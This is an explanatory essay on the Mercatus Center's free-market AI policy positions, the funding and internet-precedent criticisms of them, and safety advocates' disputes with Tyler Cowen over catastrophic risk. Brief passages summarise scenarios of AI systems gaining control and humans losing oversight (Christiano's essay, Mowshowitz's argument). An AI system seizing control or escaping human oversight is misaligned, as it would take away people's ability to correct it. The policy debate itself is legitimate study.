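# Criticism of the Mercatus Center's positions on AI policy, and the replies

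## What Mercatus scholars argue about AI

The Mercatus Center is a free-market think tank on George Mason University's campus in Arlington, Virginia. Its scholars have written about artificial intelligence (AI) policy for about a decade. Most of them oppose licensing, which would require developers to get official permission before training or releasing a model, and most oppose restricting AI before anyone has shown that it does harm. Progressive groups, academics and AI safety advocates have criticised this position for reasons ranging from Mercatus's funding to its treatment of catastrophic risk (the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or worse). The position grew out of a general view of how societies learn to live with new technology that is older than today's AI systems.

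### The institution and its programme

Richard Fink founded the center at Rutgers University in 1980 as the Center for the Study of Market Processes. It moved to George Mason University in the mid-1980s and was renamed Mercatus, the Latin word for "market", in 1999. Although it is based at George Mason, Mercatus employs its own staff and is privately funded. It takes no money from the university or any government. The Koch family has been a major donor since the 1980s. Mercatus had 233 staff in 2024 and revenue of $48.3 million in 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen chairs the board.

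Mercatus aims to influence policy as well as study it. Its scholars testify before Congress, file comments with agencies and work directly with officials. In 2001 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal rules, asked the public which regulations to revise or scrap. Of the 71 proposals it received, 44 came from Mercatus.

*What's Next for Mercatus in 2026*, a newsletter of 8 January 2026 by Ben Brophy, a Mercatus vice president, sets out the center's current plans for AI. AI is one of five areas of work listed, alongside housing, public debt, labour markets and a programme for young scholars. Brophy complains that anxiety about the speed of AI too often produces blunt rules, written for older models, that could block future advances. According to Brophy, Mercatus researchers argue for "post-hoc accountability over prior restraint" and warn against model-based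 regulation and premature licensing. The newsletter is about as close as Mercatus comes to an institutional position on AI, because Brophy is an officer of the center describing its programme.

Accountability after harm means lawsuits, penalties and the enforcement of general law once damage has occurred. The term "prior restraint" comes from free-speech law. The First Amendment bars the government from requiring authorization before someone speaks, although courts may punish defamation or obscenity afterwards. Some opponents of licensing apply this rule directly to AI. According to Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, the former Mercatus scholar Adam Thierer holds that government oversight of model releases could violate it.

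Model-based regulation applies to an AI model because of its properties, usually the amount of computation used to train it, however the model is used. In *Compounding Intelligence*, Nabeel Qureshi (2024) cites President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, which required companies to notify the government when a training run passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (10²³ for models trained on biological sequences). The alternative is to regulate uses, such as lending or medical diagnosis. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that use-based regulation appeals to its advocates because it lets model developers experiment without licences or numerous, complicated technical standards.

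### Who has spoken, and from where

Mercatus prints a notice on its policy briefs and special studies saying that the views in them are not official positions of the center or the university. Critics sometimes attribute to Mercatus what a scholar wrote years after leaving the center.

Adam Thierer was a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center from 2010 to 2022, according to the center's *Adam Thierer* profile, and has since worked at the R Street Institute, another think tank in Washington. He made his best-known recent proposal for R Street. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) urged members of a House committee to adopt a moratorium as the answer to premature AI regulation.

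Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, has changed jobs several times since early 2025. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025), a paper from April of that year, lists him on its title page as a research fellow at Mercatus and a fellow of both Fathom and the Foundation for American Innovation. That spring he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he was the main staff drafter of the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. By 24 September, when the podcaster Robert Wiblin recorded an interview with him, he was at the Foundation for American Innovation. In mid-2026 he said on The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, that he was going to OpenAI to build a policy team for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. His plan for private certification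 of AI developers dates from his last weeks at Mercatus, and he has written his later work as a former Mercatus scholar.

Others wrote while they were at the center, though not always under its name. Cowen uses a personal blog to make his best-known argument on AI, that nobody can forecast its long-run effects well enough to justify halting it. Ryan Hauser, a research fellow, publishes mainly on a personal Substack, whose interviews Mercatus lists among its own commentary. Matthew Mittelsteadt was a research fellow when Mercatus issued his brief for federal policymakers in October 2024. Mercatus published Qureshi's special study in July 2024. Satya Marar wrote as a Mercatus scholar on an outside blog in March 2026.

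### Permissionless innovation and the case for it

Most of these authors share the principle that new technologies should be allowed by default, with rules added only when serious harm is shown. Thierer named it in the title of a book for Mercatus, *Permissionless Innovation*. Under the rival precautionary principle, a government may restrict a risky activity before anyone has proved the harm. The developer may then have to show safety, whereas under permissionless innovation the people who want a restriction must show damage.

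Mercatus has adopted the idea as an institution. On the center's *Technology and Innovation* page, staff describe their research as making the case that experimentation "should generally be permitted by default". Thierer had applied the idea to drones, driverless cars, wearable devices and the internet of things before he turned to AI. In 2017 Mercatus published *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a paper he worked on.

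The theory starts from the premise that people cannot foresee how a new technology will develop. Matthew Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Shaping the AI Revolution*, a brief he prepared with Ball, recalls that the electric bulb Thomas Edison demonstrated in 1879 burned for between a few hours and a few days, and that physicists would not discover the electron for almost two decades. By 1930 most American factories, offices and homes had electricity. On this view, no legislator in 1879 could have written sensible rules for that world. Qureshi makes the same point about the printing press and the spinning jenny, whose inventors did not foresee their effects.

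Mercatus scholars argue that waiting does not reveal AI's downsides, though a cautious person might see ignorance of them as a reason to wait. People find out what a technology does badly by using it widely, and in Mittelsteadt's words "policymakers cannot mitigate AI's downsides without knowing what they are". Laboratory tests cannot certify a model as free of risk, so a rule that holds a model back until it is certified as risk-free would also delay the experience from which regulators might learn.

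Early rules also tend to stay in place. A legislature that writes a technical standard into law has to amend the law to change it, while AI developers release stronger models every few months. Qureshi opposes mandatory safety tests because researchers are still working out what to measure, and a mandate would lock in an early guess. To take a small example, the Food and Drug Administration approved medical devices on the assumption that they would not change afterward. Machine-learning software keeps changing, so the agency has had to propose a more flexible process for updates.

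The next step in the argument is that officials who respond to blame will refuse too much. Regulators are blamed when they approve a product that injures people, because the victims can be identified. When they block a product that would have saved lives, no one can name the people it would have saved. Qureshi's example is nuclear power. By his account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactors between the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and 2012. American reactor technology stalled for decades, and the danger of nuclear war remained. Marar (2026) tries to put a number on such losses in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, citing a 2022 study of the European Union's data protection law and reporting that 33% fewer new apps entered the European market than expected. The figure covers apps of every quality, so it measures the number of apps lost more directly than their value.

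Mercatus scholars argue that even without new AI rules, a great deal of existing law applies to AI. Fraud, assault and theft have been crimes for centuries, and they remain crimes when the offender uses a language model. By the autumn of 2024, the Food and Drug Administration had used its ordinary powers to approve more than 900 devices that include AI. The Federal Communications Commission ruled that an existing statute on robocalls covers AI-generated voices. Mittelsteadt concludes that governments should regulate conduct rather than models, because a society's idea of wrongdoing changes far more slowly than its technology. Marar also favors relying on courts, which apply general principles to new facts case by case. Marar thinks they are less open to political bias or capture by industry than legislatures and agencies are.

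Mercatus scholars' historical model for AI policy is the American internet of the 1990s. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post. The following year the Clinton administration published a framework for electronic commerce that called for the private sector to lead and governments to avoid undue restrictions. Nobody needed a licence to open an online shop, a search engine or a social network, and American companies came to lead the world in all three. Advocates of permissionless innovation credit much of that lead to this legal approach, though academic critics dispute that. The advocates cite Europe, which regulated more heavily, as the counterexample. After leaving Mercatus, Thierer warned on The Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, that piling up AI mandates would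 make America like Europe, "where innovation goes to die".

This argument does not depend on AI being safe. Even if officials and developers are badly wrong about what AI will do, under a permissive default victims, courts and competitors can see the resulting injuries, and people can then write a rule for the fault that occurred. When officials wrongly refuse permission, products never appear, and hardly anyone is in a position to notice. A society that expects to be wrong therefore has reason to prefer the permissive default, because it can find the errors. Qureshi adds that national restraint would achieve little. Chips would keep getting faster and open models would keep improving in other countries, so a slowdown in the United States would mainly leave Americans less prepared for powerful AI when it came.

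### How far the scholars differ

Within this common outline the authors disagree about the future of AI, and to some extent about what the government should do.

Marar is the most orthodox. Marar welcomes the "permissionless innovation" approach of the legislative framework for AI that the Trump administration published in 2026, and its plan for federal law to override a patchwork of state AI rules. But Marar objects that the framework omits a national privacy standard, which would likewise override the laws of more than 20 states, and that it does too little to speed up permits for data centers. Marar also wants employers to be able to deduct the full cost of training workers to use AI, and wants antitrust agencies to act on evidence of harm to competition, not on theories about where markets may tip. Marar focuses on cost and competition throughout and does not discuss catastrophic risk.

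Mittelsteadt wants a more capable state than the phrase "light-touch" might suggest. His brief sets out eleven options, many of which would cost public money: more staff for the national database of software vulnerabilities, scholarships for AI specialists who enter federal service, research on tools to trace AI-generated content, and authority for the government's AI Safety Institute to survey emerging problems. If the government is to act after harm occurs, it must be able to detect the harm and respond quickly. He cites a 2020 executive order that told federal agencies to work out which of their powers applied to AI, with which only 12 percent complied.

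Hauser makes a more philosophical argument in *machine culture*, objecting to debates that frame AI as apocalypse or paradise. Once someone places infinite value on avoiding damnation or reaching glory, Hauser argues, no ordinary cost or benefit can outweigh it, and practical, decentralized governance looks irrelevant or even dangerous. Hauser prefers to treat AI as many technologies, each with its own uses and emerging norms. The essay lists reasons to expect less from AI than predicted, including a war over Taiwan and slow adoption, and mentions good grounds for doubting superintelligence. Hauser still warns that advances in AI will create extreme threats as well as extreme opportunities "that we ignore at our peril".

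Qureshi recommends similar policies despite a nearly opposite forecast. Qureshi argues in the study that computing power, data and better algorithms make AI progress unusually predictable, and advises readers to prepare for superhuman AI by the end of the decade even if the chances are low. But Qureshi finds the existential risk scenarios (in which AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects) too vague to guide policy. The example is an essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which people gradually lose the ability to judge whether automated systems are meeting their goals, and with it their influence over society. Qureshi sees this as the same fear of change that people have had about every major technology, and asks why they would fail to adjust this time.

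On misuse, Qureshi relies on a January 2024 RAND Corporation exercise, which found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a large biological attack. Qureshi limited the conclusion to that generation of models, which newer ones have long since overtaken. Qureshi proposes hardening power grids, water systems and hospitals against attack, whoever or whatever carries it out.

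Qureshi rejects licensing for open-source models as authoritarian and probably unconstitutional. But in the same study, Qureshi argues that "the mere possibility" of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, strengthens the case for some monitoring, whether or not it is likely. Qureshi calls it "eminently reasonable" to require companies to disclose when they train a model above a certain size, and to require large data centers to verify who their customers are. Both requirements would apply before any harm had occurred.

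## Progressive and academic critics on funding and the internet era

Progressive groups and academics make two main criticisms of the Mercatus position. The first is that Mercatus scholars argue for what the center's donors want. The second is that light regulation of the internet, which those scholars hold up as a model for AI, left markets concentrated and harms unaddressed. Critics who write about funding usually name Mercatus, while critics of the internet precedent mostly attack light-touch policy in general.

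### The charge about donors

In December 2025 DeSmog, a news site that investigates the fossil fuel industry, published Geoff Dembicki's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show*. The main documents come from Americans for Prosperity, a political group created by the oil and gas billionaire Charles Koch. In March 2025 the group urged the federal office then developing the AI Action Plan to "clear the red tape" holding back energy supplies for data centers. Its analysts also complained that more than 800 state proposals to regulate AI were "couched in fear of the technology". Dembicki suggests a commercial motive. Koch's companies sell fossil fuels, and more data centers may increase demand for them. Koch, Inc. also said in October 2025 that its real estate arm was moving into building data centers.

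The article mentions Mercatus in connection with Ball, a former fellow there who helped draft the Action Plan. Dembicki adds that Mercatus has received millions of dollars from the Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation. The article is good evidence of a lobbying campaign by Americans for Prosperity, but it reports only these two connections to Mercatus and quotes none of the center's documents.

The Tech Transparency Project's *Find Out Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* (2021) makes a similar charge about technology companies. The project used voluntary disclosures by Google, Facebook and Amazon to build a database of at least 771 organizations that had taken money from one or more of them since 2015. Mercatus is one of 58 funded by all three. The project says Mercatus consistently argues for less intervention in tech markets, "an appealing position for the country's biggest tech companies".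 Michelle Kuppersmith, director of the watchdog Campaign for Accountability, went further in the press release, *New Searchable Database Shows Which Groups Get Big Tech Funding* (2021), and spoke of "Big Tech's paid praise".

The database gives no amounts, so it does not show whether the three companies paid for a conference table or a research programme. The 58 groups also include the American Antitrust Institute, which generally favors tougher enforcement against dominant companies, and the governors' associations of both parties. Companies that give this widely are at least sometimes buying access or goodwill, so a group's presence on the list is weak evidence that the companies bought its opinions.

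### What the tax filings show

Mercatus gets almost all of its revenue from contributions. ProPublica's *Mercatus Center Inc*, a compilation of the center's tax filings, shows contributions of $37.3 million in the year to August 2024, about 95% of revenue. Contributions for fiscal years 2021 to 2024 totaled $182.0 million.

Finding out who gave the money is much harder. Most American charities file a Form 990 each year, in which they name the organizations they give to, but the public copy need not name their donors. Researchers therefore search other organizations' filings for grants to Mercatus. This works when a foundation pays Mercatus directly, but not when the money passes through an intermediary.

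The largest intermediary is the George Mason University Foundation, a legally independent body that manages private gifts for the university's benefit. Its *Form 990* for the year to June 2023 lists a single grant of $28.8 million to Mercatus for "program support", equal to about 63% of the contributions Mercatus reported for its own, slightly later, fiscal year. (The form gives a tax number that is not Mercatus's own, but the name and city match.) Donors usually tell the foundation what their gifts are for. According to the foundation's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Supplementary Information*, $91.4 million of the $92.7 million in contributions it received in the year to June 2025 carried donor restrictions. The foundation should therefore know whose money it is passing to Mercatus, but the public is shown only the total.

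Vanguard Charitable, the second-largest funding source, offers donor-advised funds. A donor pays money into an account, takes the tax deduction at once and later recommends which charities should receive the money. Public filings then show a grant from Vanguard Charitable, whoever the donor was.

Grantable's *Mercatus Center Inc*, a profile on a commercial site that aggregates filings, puts grants to Mercatus at $259.0 million for 2021 to 2024. That cannot be right, since Mercatus reported only $182.0 million in contributions. The profile lists a university foundation grant of $24,613,914 twice for 2024, while the site's page on the foundation, *George Mason University Foundation Inc*, lists it once. Grantable lists eight grants from the foundation to Mercatus over the four years, worth $210.9 million. If it counted every foundation grant twice, the foundation gave about $105 million and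 grants from all sources totaled about $154 million, which is consistent with the filings. On that estimate, the foundation and Vanguard Charitable (about $34.5 million) supplied roughly three-quarters of Mercatus's contributions. This share is approximate because the organizations' fiscal years do not line up exactly.

The public record is consistent with Koch donations supplying most of the Mercatus Center's budget or a good deal less. *George Mason University Foundation Inc*, from another aggregator, Granted AI, shows that the Charles Koch Foundation gave the university foundation $23.7 million in 2024. The university foundation passed a similar amount, $24.6 million, to Mercatus that year, but this may not have been mostly the same money, because Koch gifts to George Mason also pay for other things. For example, the Charles Koch Foundation's *2018 George Mason University Economics Agreement*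 (2021) supports three faculty posts in the economics department, whose holders would also be affiliated with Mercatus.

Older figures suggest how the funding route changed. DeSmog's *Mercatus Center, George Mason University*, a profile that relies partly on unverified data, records $9.1 million in direct grants from the Charles Koch foundation up to 2015. These grants peaked at $3.9 million in 2006, and the only one listed after 2008 is for $11,000. The profile attributes $51.1 million over the whole period to the university foundation. Personal ties lasted longer, with Charles Koch still on the Mercatus board in the filing for 2019. The 2024 filing lists as directors Richard Fink, who was an executive vice president of Koch Industries in 2015, and Brian Hooks, who was president of the Charles Koch Foundation that year.

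The donors Grantable can identify are mostly conservative or free-market foundations such as Sarah Scaife ($1.5 million over the four years) and Bradley ($1.4 million), along with the John Templeton Foundation ($3.1 million). A few donors do not fit the critics' account well. Effective Ventures, a charity central to the effective altruism movement, gave about $184,000 in 2021. Many advocates of AI safety rules come from that movement. A fund of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, gave a total of $500,000 in 2023 and 2024, but the half given in 2024 was for a grants programme in Africa and the Caribbean.

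Think tanks can disclose more than the law requires. The Niskanen Center (2026), another policy group in Washington, publishes a monthly list of everyone giving $10,000 or more, with the amounts and the departments that benefit, though donors can ask to be listed as anonymous. People outside the progressive movement also worry about hidden funding. In April 2026, the Trump administration announced an initiative to expose it (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding*, 2026).

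### Control, selection and amplification

Even if Koch and the technology companies did supply most of the money, critics could mean any of three things by the charge, each of which needs different evidence. Donors might dictate conclusions, select scholars who already agree with them, or give such scholars a bigger audience.

None of these critics offers the evidence needed to show that donors dictate Mercatus's conclusions on AI, such as a contract, an altered draft or a scholar who lost a job over their conclusions. The Tech Transparency Project cites a case of the last kind, but it involves New America, a left-leaning think tank that ousted a prominent critic of Google after reportedly receiving a complaint from Schmidt, then a major donor. Timing also counts somewhat against the idea that Koch's AI investments explain the center's views. Mercatus was publishing on AI in 2017, three years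 before Koch's company announced a partnership with the software firm C3 AI and eight years before it announced its move into data centers. This argument does not apply to Google, Facebook and Amazon, which already had a great deal at stake. It is also hard to see which donor would have ordered Qureshi's proposal that companies disclose large training runs.

There is better evidence that donors sought and got a say in hiring. In 2018 George Mason released donor agreements that a former student, Samantha Parsons, had sought for years under freedom of information law. DeSmog's profile describes agreements under which the Koch foundation would endow the salaries of professors at Mercatus and donors could choose two of the five members of the selection committee. The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, conceded that the agreements "fall short of the standards of academic independence I expect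 any gift to meet". The donors' two choices could not outvote the other three members, and the agreements covered professors, not the research fellows who have written most of the center's AI policy papers. A donor who helps choose the board can also influence hiring, though less visibly.

The Charles Koch Institute replied that the agreements were old and inactive, and that they "did not allow us to cause the university to hire certain professors" or to make decisions about research. The mission statement in the Mercatus Center's *Form 990* (2025) refers to "sound interdisciplinary research" and to solutions that "maximize individual freedom and prosperity". Under the notice on the center's publications, each author is responsible for the views expressed. Neither statement sets rules about what donors may ask for. The mission statement fits the selection account, since a center that openly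 seeks solutions of one kind will tend to hire people who expect to find them.

Amplification is the easiest of the three to establish. In the year to August 2024, Mercatus spent $10.2 million on applied policy research and $7.1 million on students, some of whom will become officials and scholars. Between 2000 and 2005, according to DeSmog, it spent $227,000 on more than 400 trips by government officials and their aides. Without donors, far fewer people in Washington would have heard the case for permissionless innovation, though the same is true of every think tank's ideas, including those of Mercatus's critics.

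None of this shows that an argument is wrong. Regulators may refuse too much, no matter who funded the paper that argues it. But if donors favor people with a certain outlook, agreement among ten Mercatus scholars on licensing is weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent scholars. This matters most on questions that the reader cannot check, such as how courts would handle a new kind of injury.

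Free-market groups also make this sort of charge. R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work* recounts a dispute from early 2025 over the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that supported a working group on state AI legislation. The bills would have required developers to share information about training data and processes, and required companies that use AI to assess their systems for bias. R Street and Mercatus both targeted the Forum. On 24 January Thierer, by then at R Street, publicly pressed the Forum's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, about its part in promoting the bills. Polonetsky called the Forum a "neutral facilitator", but a month later the Forum left the working group, saying it wanted to keep its reputation for neutrality. Senator Ted Cruz then accused it of hiding its work to shape AI policy while receiving federal grants.

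The bills had real weaknesses, and consumer groups disliked them too, because a company could escape the duties by having a person sign off on the AI's output. That objection would be equally valid if the Forum had published every email. The two sides tend to disagree about whether scrutiny of funding is accountability or intimidation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites a Cruz investigation of an AI nonprofit that April as a case of Republicans politically targeting advocates of regulation.

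### The dispute over the internet precedent

Mercatus scholars credit the light regulation of the 1990s for much of America's lead in technology. The critics reply that this history leaves out the harms of that approach.

Writing in 2025, AI Now objects to what it calls an "attack on AI regulation as anti-innovation". It recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but within fifteen months was lobbying against a minor safety provision. AI Now takes this as a sign that companies support rules only while regulation seems remote. It also thinks that talk of existential risk has drawn attention away from faulty and discriminatory systems already in use, and has brought governments closer to the companies they should be supervising.

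AI Now's point about enforcement bears more directly on Mercatus, because the case for relying on existing law assumes that someone will enforce it. AI Now says the Trump administration gutted the federal workforce, including key staff who enforced laws against corporate dominance, and unlawfully fired Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. A policymaker could accept everything Mittelsteadt says about regulating conduct and still find nobody left to do it. In the brief, Mittelsteadt partly anticipates this problem by calling for more government expertise, but advocates who want both fewer rules and smaller agencies have no such answer.

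Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, published on 2 December, doubt that the old laws are adequate even when well enforced. (Asad Ramzanali, a progressive, is the subject of the Roosevelt Institute's *The Race to Regulate New Tech* (2026).) They borrow the idea of technical debt from programming, where engineers in a hurry take shortcuts and each new feature built on them takes more work than the last. Regulatory debt builds up when a government handles new technologies with "laws written for separate purposes, other industries, and a different political economy".

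These critics argue that Congress never dealt with the problems of search engines, app stores, cloud computing and data brokers, which led to concentrated markets and widespread corporate surveillance. AI developers now train their models on this data, rent capacity from the same cloud services and reach customers through the same search engines and app stores. A law that covers only a few frontier developers would therefore miss much of the problem. On this view, the flexibility that Mercatus scholars describe, such as a communications regulator stretching a robocall statute to cover AI voices, seems like another stopgap.

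Ramzanali and Lenhart add that governments without suitable laws still intervene, but less predictably. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic had to withdraw its latest models after the Commerce Department invoked export controls, and officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. A company that dislikes regulation might well prefer a published statute to this kind of intervention. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

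*Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, takes a middle position. It draws on interviews with technology executives, investors and members of Congress, and on an analysis of 150 AI bills. It calls the choice between regulating and not regulating a false one, and proposes combining standards that government and industry write together, a market for independent audits, and liability. The interviews offer informed opinions rather than measurements of what regulation would have done. One chief executive called social media an unprecedented propaganda weapon and concluded, "We missed the train. We should have regulated social media." An investor said that being "overly prescriptive" about AI at this stage would be a mistake.

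The paper opens with a court case that arguably helps Mercatus. In 1928 a storm off New Jersey sank barges towed by two tugboats that had no working radio receivers and so missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand ruled in 1932 that the owners were negligent anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. The court thus raised a safety standard without any new regulation, much as Marar would want, though only four years after the barges sank.

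The free-market reply to these critics rests on growth and the cost of compliance. An audit or impact assessment takes a larger share of a small company's budget than of Google's, so a rule aimed at dominant companies may protect them from competitors. The evidence includes the fall in new apps that Marar attributes to European data protection law, and the Forum's state bills raised the same worry about new entrants. Legislators can reduce this cost by exempting small companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that California and New York apply their frontier AI laws only to the largest developers. The objection is therefore much stronger against rules on everyone who uses AI than against rules on a few laboratories.

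The growth argument is harder to test. American internet companies outgrew European ones under lighter rules, but the United States also had more venture capital and a large market with one main language. Comparing two economies cannot separate these causes. The critics' claim that regulation would have prevented monopoly is also hard to test. Google and Facebook became dominant in Europe too, under stricter privacy law, which suggests that the economics of search and social networks would have produced some concentration under either approach. The critics have better evidence that harms went unaddressed.

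Both sides also cite Europe's recent retreat from AI regulation, though the delay to parts of the EU's AI Act is compatible with either side's explanation. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, an article for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, points out that Brussels is delaying parts of the act while American legislators rush to write new laws. On this reading, European officials have learned the drawbacks of regulating early. AI Now had already noted the European Commission's withdrawal of a planned AI liability directive, but blames a rightward shift among voters, pressure from Washington and the wish to build a European AI industry.

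In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for a standardized, independently verified system for tracking the harms that AI causes. Progressive critics could use it to show what existing law misses. Mercatus scholars arguably need it more, because a policy of waiting for serious harm before adding rules works only if someone tracks the harm.

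## AI safety critics on uncertainty and catastrophe

AI safety advocates worry about a single failure so large that nobody could correct it afterwards, while critics of the internet precedent worry about harms that accumulate as the law stays the same. Much of the safety advocates' dispute has been with the Mercatus chairman, Tyler Cowen, who argues about AI in his own name, and their replies address him rather than the center.

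### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

On 27 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cowen posted *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) on Marginal Revolution, the blog he shares with the economist Alex Tabarrok. The Free Press, an online newspaper, reprinted it in May. Cowen (2023) writes that most Americans alive today have known only American dominance and fairly slow technological change, and that AI will end the slow change. He thinks the good will considerably outweigh the bad, though there will be plenty of bad.

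Cowen mainly compares AI to the printing press, which made the scientific revolution possible but also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler and contributed to Europe's wars of religion. He stresses, as Qureshi did a year later, that nobody foresaw these effects, and he says the same of fire and fossil fuels. Yet he argues that anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press. He concludes that we should respond to predictions of AI catastrophe with "radical agnosticism" and consider every specific scenario fairly unlikely.

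Cowen also argues that clever people talk themselves into pessimism because destroying things is easier than creating them. A person who imagines the future from a blank slate can describe the end of the world in a sentence, but struggles to describe how a transformed society would hold together. The longer they argue, the gloomier their conclusion becomes. Cowen calls the result an illusion of predictability, and is especially wary of arguments with nine parts and eight newly invented concepts.

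Cowen then considers the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land, and replies that nobody can stay on the ground. He argues that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, with a war in Ukraine and a threat to Taiwan, and that a country that rejected AI would face the upheaval without the benefits, which might include help against other existential risks. If Americans waited, China might build the technology instead. He sees no prospect of an international agreement, since governments could not even revive the World Trade Organization. But he does favor work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, a Mercatus grant program.

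### The safe uncertainty fallacy

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander soon replied on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He summarized Cowen's reasoning as saying that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, so he too thought humanity would probably survive, but he objected to the inference. He looked for a stronger version of the argument, considered three, and rejected them all.

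Perhaps Cowen means that things rarely wipe out humanity, so without strong evidence we should stay close to that low base rate. Alexander asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what would happen next, and nobody would find that reassuring. Neither alien starships nor machines more intelligent than people have a base rate, though one can always construct something similar. Of a hundred or so major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none has killed everyone, which suggests a rate of about 0%. But Alexander counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human ancestor and replaced it, which suggests about 100%. This second count is loose, because some of those species may have evolved into their successors. Still, the estimate depends almost entirely on which comparison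 one chooses, and Cowen gives no argument for choosing inventions.

On another reading, extinction is improbable because it is only one of a great many possible futures. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries, or they might want to buy uranium, and with enough imagination one could get the chance of an attack below 1%. This fails because the futures on such a list are not equally likely or equally specific. Their probabilities also add up. If a person lists 100 equally likely futures and humanity dies out in 30 of them, the chance of extinction is 30%, although each future has a chance of only 1%.

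The last reading is that an unproven danger counts as zero risk. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. There was also no evidence that it could not, and it did spread that way. When proof is missing, people have to make a best guess, and Alexander complains that Cowen avoids making one by calling extinction a "distant possibility", which could mean 1% or 33%.

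Alexander makes one doubtful claim of his own, that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. By that rule, a person who knew nothing would give 50% to extinction, 50% to universal wealth and 50% to hardly any change, which is impossible if only one of them can happen. The rule's results depend on how one divides up the possibilities, the same fault Alexander finds in the long list of alien motives. However, his criticism of Cowen does not depend on this rule.

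Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who agrees with Cowen about most technologies and was happy to see people use GPT-4, raised different objections. He argues that systems that are smarter and faster than people, can copy themselves, and have been given goals will tend to end up in control, and that most of the worlds they might then produce are bad for humans. He denies that this fear rests on a long chain of argument or a particular scenario. In his view, past inventions turned out well because only humans were in control. Mowshowitz also thinks broad forecasts are possible even when detailed ones are not. His example is that an observer of the first fires could not have predicted the steam engine, but could reasonably have guessed that humans would come to dominate other animals.

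This partly answers the charge of false precision. But the argument still relies on contested premises, above all that people will fail to give such systems acceptable goals. Someone who doubts those premises will not find the conclusion robust.

Mowshowitz argues that the danger of China building advanced AI first does not reduce the danger of Americans building it quickly. Suppose, to use numbers he does not endorse, that humanity has a 50% chance of dying if Americans build it quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it first. That difference might justify going ahead, but the risk would still be 50%. In response to the plane analogy, he says that if everyone must board a plane eventually, he would like to spend the time before departure on airline safety.

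### Ignorance as a guide to policy

Cowen's argument fails as a claim about probability, because not knowing where a technology will lead does not make the worst outcome unlikely. Humanity's survival of past inventions is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since no one would be alive to record an invention that killed everyone.

It holds up better as advice about policy. If nobody can foresee a world with advanced AI, nobody can foresee a world that has stopped developing it either. The second world might lack cures that AI would have found, or a rival state might develop AI in secret. Someone who wants a halt therefore has to compare two unknown futures, not just point out that nobody has shown AI to be safe.

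But Cowen does not apply his agnosticism evenly. He forecasts immense benefits, a longer period of American dominance and a worse outcome if China leads. These are all medium-term predictions about a radical technology, the kind he says no one is good at making. A consistent agnostic would have to discount the benefits along with the disaster, and might then ask which mistakes people could reverse, since a government can usually lift a pause but no one can undo extinction. Pauses can also do lasting harm if a rival takes the lead or an emergency agency never closes, so reversibility favors caution but does not determine how much.

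A decent argument remains against one country halting AI development alone and indefinitely. The argument is much weaker against measures that reduce the ignorance, such as research on how models behave, and Cowen's grants suggest that he at least partly agrees.

### Models, journals and the market test

In a 2023 EconTalk podcast interview, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Cowen also argued that people worried about AI risk needed to be more convincing and were too willing to empower the state over an uncertain risk. He wanted them to build formal models, as climate scientists do, so that anyone could inspect their assumptions and test them against data.

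*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Alexander helped to write, later came closer to this, with a quantitative model of when AI would automate AI research. A critic writing as titotal found serious problems in the model. Cowen called the critique excellent and took it to show that the forecasters should have submitted their work to a journal. Mowshowitz found this lesson odd, since the criticism had taken place in public without one. Defenders of peer review answered that anonymous reviewers would have raised the problems before a large audience read the forecast, and that an editor could have insisted on changes that the forecasters chose not to make. They have a point about quality control, but reviewers could not have settled whether AI is more like a printing press or a new species.

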